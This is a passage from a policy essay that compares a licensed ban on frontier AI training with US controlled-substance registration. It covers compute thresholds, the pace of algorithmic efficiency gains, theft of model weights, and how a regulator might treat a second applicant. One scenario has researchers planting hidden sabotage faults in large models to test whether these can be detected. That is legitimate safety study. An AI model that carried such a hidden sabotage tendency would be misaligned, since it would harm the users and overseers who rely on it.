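Many of the countries whose support MAGIC would need might prefer to build their own models. Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized powers pool their chips, data and scientists to compete at the frontier. By their figures, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, but 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries outside the United States and China. Like MAGIC, their plan is multinational, but it would add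 a competitor to the race that MAGIC is meant to end.

Supporters of a ban reply that governments can reward countries that join and penalize those that refuse. Under Miotti's plan, members would get access to technical expertise, and countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and possibly sanctions. Scher and colleagues would let members keep and use AI chips under supervision but bar sales to non-members. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities, including those of a country that had never signed.

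These penalties might persuade a small country, but they are much less credible against a nuclear power. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which Scher and colleagues use as a model, has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea withdrew and built them despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this record and say that a ban on superintelligence could not tolerate even one such failure.

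The best reply is that if American and Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence built anywhere could kill their own citizens, neither country would gain by cheating, and both would have reason to press others to join. But most governments do not hold this belief. In 2023 Miotti hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit. Two years later, Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for an agreement did not yet exist.

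### The law in late 2026

No US statute requires a licence to train a frontier AI model, though a member of Congress may well have introduced a bill that would. The Institute for Law & AI wrote in its 2024 memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* that a full system for tracking and licensing the creation of these models would almost certainly require new legislation. It thought existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act and export rules, could achieve only some of the same goals.

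Existing laws on frontier AI generally let companies train models but impose duties on the companies that do. The European Union's AI Act classifies models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing "systemic risk" and requires their developers to assess the dangers and report serious incidents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with the same threshold, in 2024. The following year the state adopted a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

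In 2026 the federal government moved closer to licensing the release of AI models. A June executive order set up voluntary evaluations and, by its own text, created no licensing regime. When Anthropic then decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House invoked export controls, according to the Cato Institute. A critical essay, *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, describes this as a precedent for blocking a release and requiring a licence, and calls on Congress to write clear standards instead.

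In early August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier developers but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Cato has made a similar complaint, and because the two groups usually disagree about regulation, this is some evidence that companies felt pressure. But a company that needs permission to release a model may still train it and use it internally, so this control comes too late if a system becomes dangerous during training, as some people fear.

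Congress would need to pass legislation to carry out a treaty like MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues cite as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. As Scher and colleagues note, Congress had to amend the Clean Air Act before American law banned those chemicals. Congress also passed an act in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. For AI, it would have to define illegal training, set penalties and give an agency power to inspect data centers. It might also have to compensate owners if the government seized their chips.

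Limits on research would raise a free speech question. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this rule violates the First Amendment. The same unresolved question would arise if Congress made publishing a better way to train AI a crime.

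### Published comparisons with drug law

Published comparisons between AI licensing and drug law mostly concern the FDA's approval of medicines. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Congress that he wanted an FDA-like agency to weigh the risks and benefits of AI before large-scale use. Carpenter (2024) examined approval regulation, under which the government requires a minimum amount of experimentation on a product and bases its licensing decision at least partly on the results.

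He found several reasons to think a simple version would suit frontier AI badly. Regulators would struggle to define the product, since developers can keep changing a model. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the possible harms, and some harms could spread from place to place, unlike the side effects of most medicines.

There appears to be no published comparison of AI licensing with the scheduling of drugs under the CSA. The FDA is a poor analogy for a ban that exempts a single developer, because any company can apply to the FDA for approval to sell a medicine it has already made and tested. Under MAGIC, other companies could not lawfully make the product or apply for a licence to do so.

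## Drug registration and a frontier training ban compared

Schedule I and an exclusive training licence both forbid an activity to all but a few approved parties. Any conclusion about AI drawn from the drug cases is an inference that no court or regulator has tested. The cases are most useful on procedure, such as who judges an application and how long they may take. They are less useful on physical control, because a finished model behaves very differently from a drug.

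### A list of drugs and a quantity of computation

When police find an unknown powder, a laboratory can identify the molecule, and anyone can check whether the law lists it. The answer doesn't depend on how the powder was made and will usually be the same a year later.

Schedule I lists drugs, but a training ban cannot list the models its supporters want to prevent, because those models do not exist yet. Supporters therefore propose to forbid training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. No laboratory test can detect this computation the way it can detect a drug. An inspector who found a finished model could count its weights and estimate the size of the training run, but would need the developer's records or data from the chips for a reliable figure. Prosecutors in a drug case can show the court the drug, but in a training case they would have to prove how someone made a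 model that might be legal to own.

Even honest developers could disagree about the figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that a law would have to answer:

- Does the total include the computation that produced artificial training data?
- If a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated part count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later use count as training?
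- If a model above the limit designs a more efficient successor, does the law cover the successor even though its own training run was small?

They add that companies would have a reason to prefer answers that kept their models just below the limit. A compute threshold can also miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's vetoed bill.

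Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large developers, perhaps those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. This suits duties such as reporting, which fall on a few known companies, but it suits a ban less well because a ban must also bind small or secret developers that nobody has identified. The CSA uses both methods, since its schedules define the forbidden substances and its registrations apply to a particular person at a particular place. An AI law could likewise base the ban on a compute threshold and the licence on rules about the developer.

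Congress dealt with new molecules by treating close analogues of Schedule I and II drugs as if they were listed. A similar rule for AI might cover any training run that would produce a model as capable as a forbidden one. But a chemist can compare two finished molecules, whereas a developer would have to predict a model's capabilities before training it. A criminal law that depended on such predictions would be unfair to honest developers, and dishonest ones could easily dispute it.

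### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose Congress bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in both Miotti's plan and MIRI's draft treaty. Better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If that amount falls threefold each year, a model that originally needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP two years later. If it falls sixfold each year, the model would need about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP.

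The threefold figure is rounded from a 2024 estimate. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that estimate covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a confidence interval of about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which places 179 models on a single scale of ability using scores from 38 benchmarks. The paper uses three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much ability extra computation adds. It attributes the remaining improvement over time to better methods. The estimate of that improvement varies from none to fiftyfold depending on the family, so sixfold is only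 the middle of a very wide range.

In February 2026, Anson Ho, who also led the sixfold study, put the rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. He gave this figure in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". No later title on the group's page *AI software progress*, which runs to September 2026, refers to a new estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest central figure. It tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least computation so far, and finds that the computation needed halves every two months.

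The table applies these rates to the 10²⁴ limit. The last column uses MIRI's calculation that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest group its draft treaty leaves unmonitored, take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run needs after two years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²³ | about 25 weeks |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ | about 11 weeks |
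| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | about 3 weeks |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²² | about 1 week |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | about 5 hours |

At the start, those chips would have needed about two years for the same run. Chips also get cheaper, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation as the year before. Together with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of reaching a given level of ability about 15-fold in two years.

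These rates may overstate what would happen under a ban, because they come from years when developers were rapidly increasing the size of their training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scales, the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* accounts for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6, or roughly 9 percent a year, did not depend on scale. If only that part continued under a ban, a run that needed 10²⁴ FLOP would still need about 8.4 × 10²³ after two years, so the threshold would become outdated very slowly.

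That is probably too hopeful. According to Epoch AI, the experiments behind the result used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and left out improvements made after the main training stage. The ban also would not confine outsiders to the small gains that don't depend on scale, because a developer who found a design that worked especially well at 10²³ FLOP could lawfully use it under a 10²⁴ limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) agrees that past estimates mix the effects of software and scale, but points out that researchers might learn to predict large runs from small experiments. An exclusive licence has a further weakness, because the licensed developer could keep finding better methods at large scale and outsiders could use any that leaked.

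The regulator would have to keep lowering the compute threshold as training became more efficient. Drug law offers a precedent, since DEA can temporarily place a new substance in Schedule I after 30 days' notice. But adding an obscure synthetic drug usually affects few lawful users. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a threshold tied to a fixed level of model ability would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in two years. A ban that at first covered a few large companies would then reach university laboratories, because anyone who ran 16 H100s for a little over a week would need a licence.

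### What a thief takes

The CSA's inventories and order forms depend on the fact that stolen drugs are missing from the stock, so a registrant can count what remains and tell how much was taken. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would not reveal the theft.

The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer that much in a little over two hours. During ordinary training, developers also spread copies over many chips and save intermediate versions. A regulator would have to protect all of these, and Barnett thinks a developer could extract its own weights from secure hardware more easily than an outsider could.

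The CSA forbids unauthorized possession as well as manufacture, so it also covers whoever ends up with stolen drugs. A law that banned only training would not cover someone who ran a stolen model. Congress could make it a crime to possess stolen weights, but police would struggle to enforce this because running a model takes so little hardware. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Unlike marijuana, which is gone once smoked, a stolen model can serve any number of users and still be copied.

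Ending a licence would raise a similar problem. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of Manufacturers, Distributors, and Dispensers of Controlled Substances* (2023), a drug registration lapses when its holder goes out of business. Officials can then collect the remaining stock or watch someone destroy it. If a licensed AI developer closed or lost its licence, no inspector could confirm that it had deleted every copy of its models. Barnett calls this an unsolved problem.

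These differences strengthen the case for preventing dangerous training, because later controls would be much less effective. They also weaken the case for exempting one developer, since its facility would create copies that everyone else would have to keep contained.

### Whether fewer sites are safer

A fixed national quota weakens DEA's argument that each additional drug manufacturer raises the risk of diversion. If ten farms each lose 1 percent of their crop, they lose no more in total than a single farm of their combined size that also loses 1 percent.

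For model weights, the number of sites matters directly, because one theft gives the thief the whole model. If each of *n* independent sites has a chance *p* of losing a copy in a given year, the chance that at least one loses a copy is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 2 percent, for example, the yearly risk would be about 10 percent with five sites and about 18 percent with ten. DEA's presumption against newcomers therefore makes more sense for frontier AI than it did for a professor who wanted to grow less than 12 kilograms of marijuana.

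But the same formula gives a single site an 18 percent chance of a theft within ten years. A central laboratory would also attract the most capable spies. If they pushed its yearly risk above 10 percent, it would be more likely to suffer a theft than five ordinary sites combined, though a government could presumably afford better security for one facility than companies could for five. The calculation covers only theft, so it leaves out the haste that competition causes and the chance that a second laboratory would notice the first one's mistakes.

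Fewer licensed sites would do little good if unlicensed ones multiplied, as state-licensed marijuana farms did without federal registration. A training ban has an advantage here because cannabis grows almost anywhere, while a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Barnett also reports that relatively few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power. This could change as smuggling spreads, as smaller countries buy more chips, or as developers learn to train one model across many small clusters. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, even if they never impose a ban.

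Two details of drug registration would transfer well to AI licensing. A registration is tied to a place of business, so an AI licence could be tied to a data center instead of a company. *Title 21* of the U.S. Code also holds every Schedule I manufacturer to a quota, even a sole grower such as the University of Mississippi. Miotti's plan would exempt MAGIC from the limit on training, whereas a government that copied the CSA would give the licensed developer a yearly allowance of computation and require it to justify any increase.

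### A university applies for a second licence

Suppose Congress has licensed one developer and a university applies to become the second. Its researchers want to train several models with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, twice the legal limit. They will plant a hidden fault in some of the models, such as a tendency to sabotage certain requests, and ask a separate team to find which ones have it. The study would show whether methods for detecting such faults still work on large models. The researchers must control the training so that they can choose which models get a fault and know whether the other team is right.

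Congress has copied the first public interest factor for drug manufacturers, section 823(a)(1), and changed only what it had to:

> The regulator shall consider the need to maintain effective controls against the escape of frontier models into illegitimate channels, by limiting frontier training to a number of developers that can provide an adequate and uninterrupted supply of these models, under adequately competitive conditions, for legitimate research and commercial purposes.

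The licensed developer opposes the application, saying that it already gives scientists free access to its finished models. More than a thousand scientists use them, and the service has never failed. The university replies that it needs to change how models are trained, which it cannot do with a finished model. However, the clause refers to the supply of models, which is plentiful.

DEA reasoned similarly when it refused Craker's application because the Mississippi farm had over a ton of marijuana in storage. An AI applicant would find this reasoning even harder to defeat, because a farm can run out of marijuana, while a developer can serve one more researcher at little cost. If access counts as supply, one developer can always supply everybody, so no second applicant can ever show a shortage.

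The requirement of adequately competitive conditions would not help the university much. DEA judged competition mainly by price, and undercutting free access would be as hard as undercutting free marijuana. The government could also invite bids for the licence every five years, and the university would then have to compete for the whole national program to run one study.

Other factors favor the incumbent too. Under the fifth, DEA considers an applicant's past experience in manufacturing controlled drugs, and under a ban only the licensed developer could lawfully gain experience in frontier training. The university could cite the third factor, technical advances, but a regulator may give some factors less weight than others. The university also carries the burden of proof, and the best evidence that existing methods miss hidden faults would come from the study it wants permission to run.

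The university might lose even if the regulator adopted Craker's reading, under which a safe applicant does not have to show a shortage. Craker could argue that a small, secure farm made diversion no harder to control, but the university would hold complete copies of models above the legal limit, perhaps on a campus with hundreds of visiting scholars. The regulator could reasonably find that this increased the risk of escape, although it would have to explain why.

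### Redrafting the clause

The copied clause has two faults. It measures supply by the product when researchers may need control of the process. It also treats every new developer as a new site, although several groups could work at one. A better version might read:

1. The regulator shall limit the number of sites where anyone may train above the threshold, so far as this is necessary to prevent dangerous models from being made or from escaping.
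2. The regulator may refuse a new site only if it finds, and explains in writing, that the site would increase one of those risks.
3. When the regulator judges whether safety researchers have adequate means for their work, it shall not count access to another developer's models unless that access would allow the applicant to carry out the proposed study.
4. If the regulator refuses a new site but finds the study worthwhile and safe enough, it shall require a licensed site to run the study under the applicant's scientific direction and at cost.

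Under this version, the regulator would probably still refuse the university its own site. But the third provision would stop the regulator from counting the free service as an adequate substitute, because researchers cannot plant a fault during training if the model is already finished. Under the fourth, the university's researchers would go to the licensed data center to choose the training data and test the results, so the number of places from which a model could escape would stay the same.

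Existing drug law gives some support to this separation of people from places. DEA let the University of Mississippi develop a suppository under a separate registration while it grew marijuana for NIDA, so one site could serve more than one program. A registrant's employees also need no registration of their own. But that exemption covers only employees, and the university's scientists would need legal protection from the licensee's instructions.

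The licensed developer would have serious objections, since visiting scientists would learn how its facility works and more people would have a chance to copy the weights. Remote access carries a risk too, because researchers could use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, distillation produced a small model in 2019 that kept 97 percent of the larger one's ability with about 3 percent of the computation. The larger model was far weaker than today's, so the same ratio may not hold. Still, a regulator would have to weigh these risks against the value of independent research. The copied clause would let the regulator avoid the question by pointing to the number of researchers who already have access.

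### A supplier that judges research

The redraft does not specify who decides whether a study is worthwhile. Drug law sensibly has HHS judge scientific merit instead of the police. With marijuana, however, HHS also controlled the only research supply through NIDA, and when HHS refused researchers, DEA did not count them as unmet demand.

A licensed AI developer would have a stronger reason than NIDA to refuse outside researchers, because it could lose its licence, or at least its permission to build a larger model, if they found a dangerous fault that its own staff had missed. NIDA would not have lost its budget if a migraine study had succeeded. Even an honest developer would find it hard to judge such a study fairly, and a government agency that had spent years defending the project might do no better.

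Someone still has to review the studies, because some could produce a dangerous model or publish a method that helps outsiders build one. A fifth provision could bar anyone with a financial or supervisory tie to the licensee from judging an application. The regulator would probably have to pay for reviewers from universities or other countries, because most experts in frontier training would work for the one developer allowed to do it. MIRI's draft treaty addresses part of this problem by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors to approve certain runs.

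### Applications that nobody answers

DEA kept newcomers out from 2016 to 2021 by leaving their applications undecided. An AI regulator would be under even more pressure to delay decisions, because an official would be blamed for approving a study that ended in disaster, while few people would notice a study that never happened.

A delay would also affect an AI study in a way it never affected a drug study, because the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls over time. If the university waited five years, as Sue Sisley did for her marijuana registration, and training became three times as efficient each year, it would then need only about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP to match the model it first proposed. The MIRI draft requires no permission below 10²² FLOP. Unless the government had lowered its limits, anyone could then train such a model, and the university would have lost its chance to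 study the fault before it became widespread.

Congress has tried setting deadlines. For growers of research marijuana, the Attorney General has 60 days after receiving a completed application to approve it or ask for more information. But an application counts as complete only when the grower has finished the ordinary review for bulk manufacturers and has begun operating a system to store and handle Schedule I drugs. DEA could therefore take years over that review without missing the deadline.

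Automatic approval after a deadline would be even riskier here than for new drug manufacturers. A sixth provision could instead let the university treat its application as refused, and appeal at once, if it had no decision within 180 days of the application's arrival.

### One treaty and three results

Drug law also requires a manufacturer's registration to comply with treaties, which for marijuana means the Single Convention. In 2009 DEA cited the Convention to keep Craker from competing with the Mississippi farm. In 2018 OLC concluded that the farm's own arrangement breached the Convention. In April 2026 the Justice Department relied on the Convention to move state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III, using a separate power over scheduling.

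Some of these positions are compatible, because a government can insist that it must buy every crop and also decide that Schedule III gives it enough control to comply. But they show how much depends on who interprets a treaty. Officials kept the 2018 opinion from the public for almost two years. The First Circuit decided both of Craker's cases without settling whether the government had read the Convention correctly, so the applicants spent two decades under a condition that no court had clarified.

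Congress might well put a similar condition in an AI law, since a national ban would probably accompany an international agreement. Officials could then cite the agreement to refuse to license a second developer. A later administration could cite it to shut down the first, or to loosen the ban without asking Congress. Some flexibility would be useful, because the compute threshold would need frequent changes. Congress could still require the government to publish any legal opinion it uses to decide applications, and could let applicants ask a court what the agreement means.

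The drug law refers to treaties in effect on May 1, 1971. Copying a fixed date would be particularly bad for an AI law, because it might exclude every later change to the agreement and so keep a threshold that better methods had already made useless. The AI law could instead refer to the agreement as amended, though Congress might then want a chance to reject changes that made more research illegal.

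### When scarcity is the aim

The most important difference is in what each law should achieve. Congress limited the number of drug manufacturers, but it wanted them to produce an adequate and uninterrupted supply for legitimate uses. Too little choice of research marijuana was therefore a failure by the law's own standard. Patients and doctors went without knowledge that better supplies might have provided, and a second farm growing a few more kilograms would have endangered few people.

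Supporters of a training ban want frontier models to be scarce. If a ban left researchers with only old, weak models, as NIDA's growers once left them with weak marijuana, many supporters would say it was working. So scientists' complaints about the Mississippi farm are poor evidence against a training ban, though they were good evidence against DEA's limits on growers. A critic of the ban would first have to show that the benefits of more frontier models outweigh the danger, and the history of marijuana can't show that.

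However, the aim fits a complete halt, under which nobody makes the next model, better than an exclusive licence. A single licensed developer may still produce extremely capable models and copy them for millions of users. The Mississippi farm could not do anything comparable, since its output depended on its fields and its quota. An exclusive licence reduces the number of developers, but it does not make frontier models scarce unless it also limits what the developer may build and release.

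Scarcity should also concern supporters of a ban, because they want to learn how to make AI safe. Schedule I made it harder to collect the evidence that would have justified moving marijuana out of it. A training ban would be similarly hard to lift if governments first required researchers to solve problems that they could study only in models above the limit.

Whether researchers need such models is disputed. MIRI's plan would let people keep using existing systems, and much safety research could continue on those. The university's study is harder to replace because it depends on training large models under controlled conditions. If detection methods that work on small models also work on large ones, researchers can do most of this research below the threshold. If they don't, someone will have to train larger models to find out where the methods fail, and the regulator will have to decide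 whether that knowledge is worth the risk.
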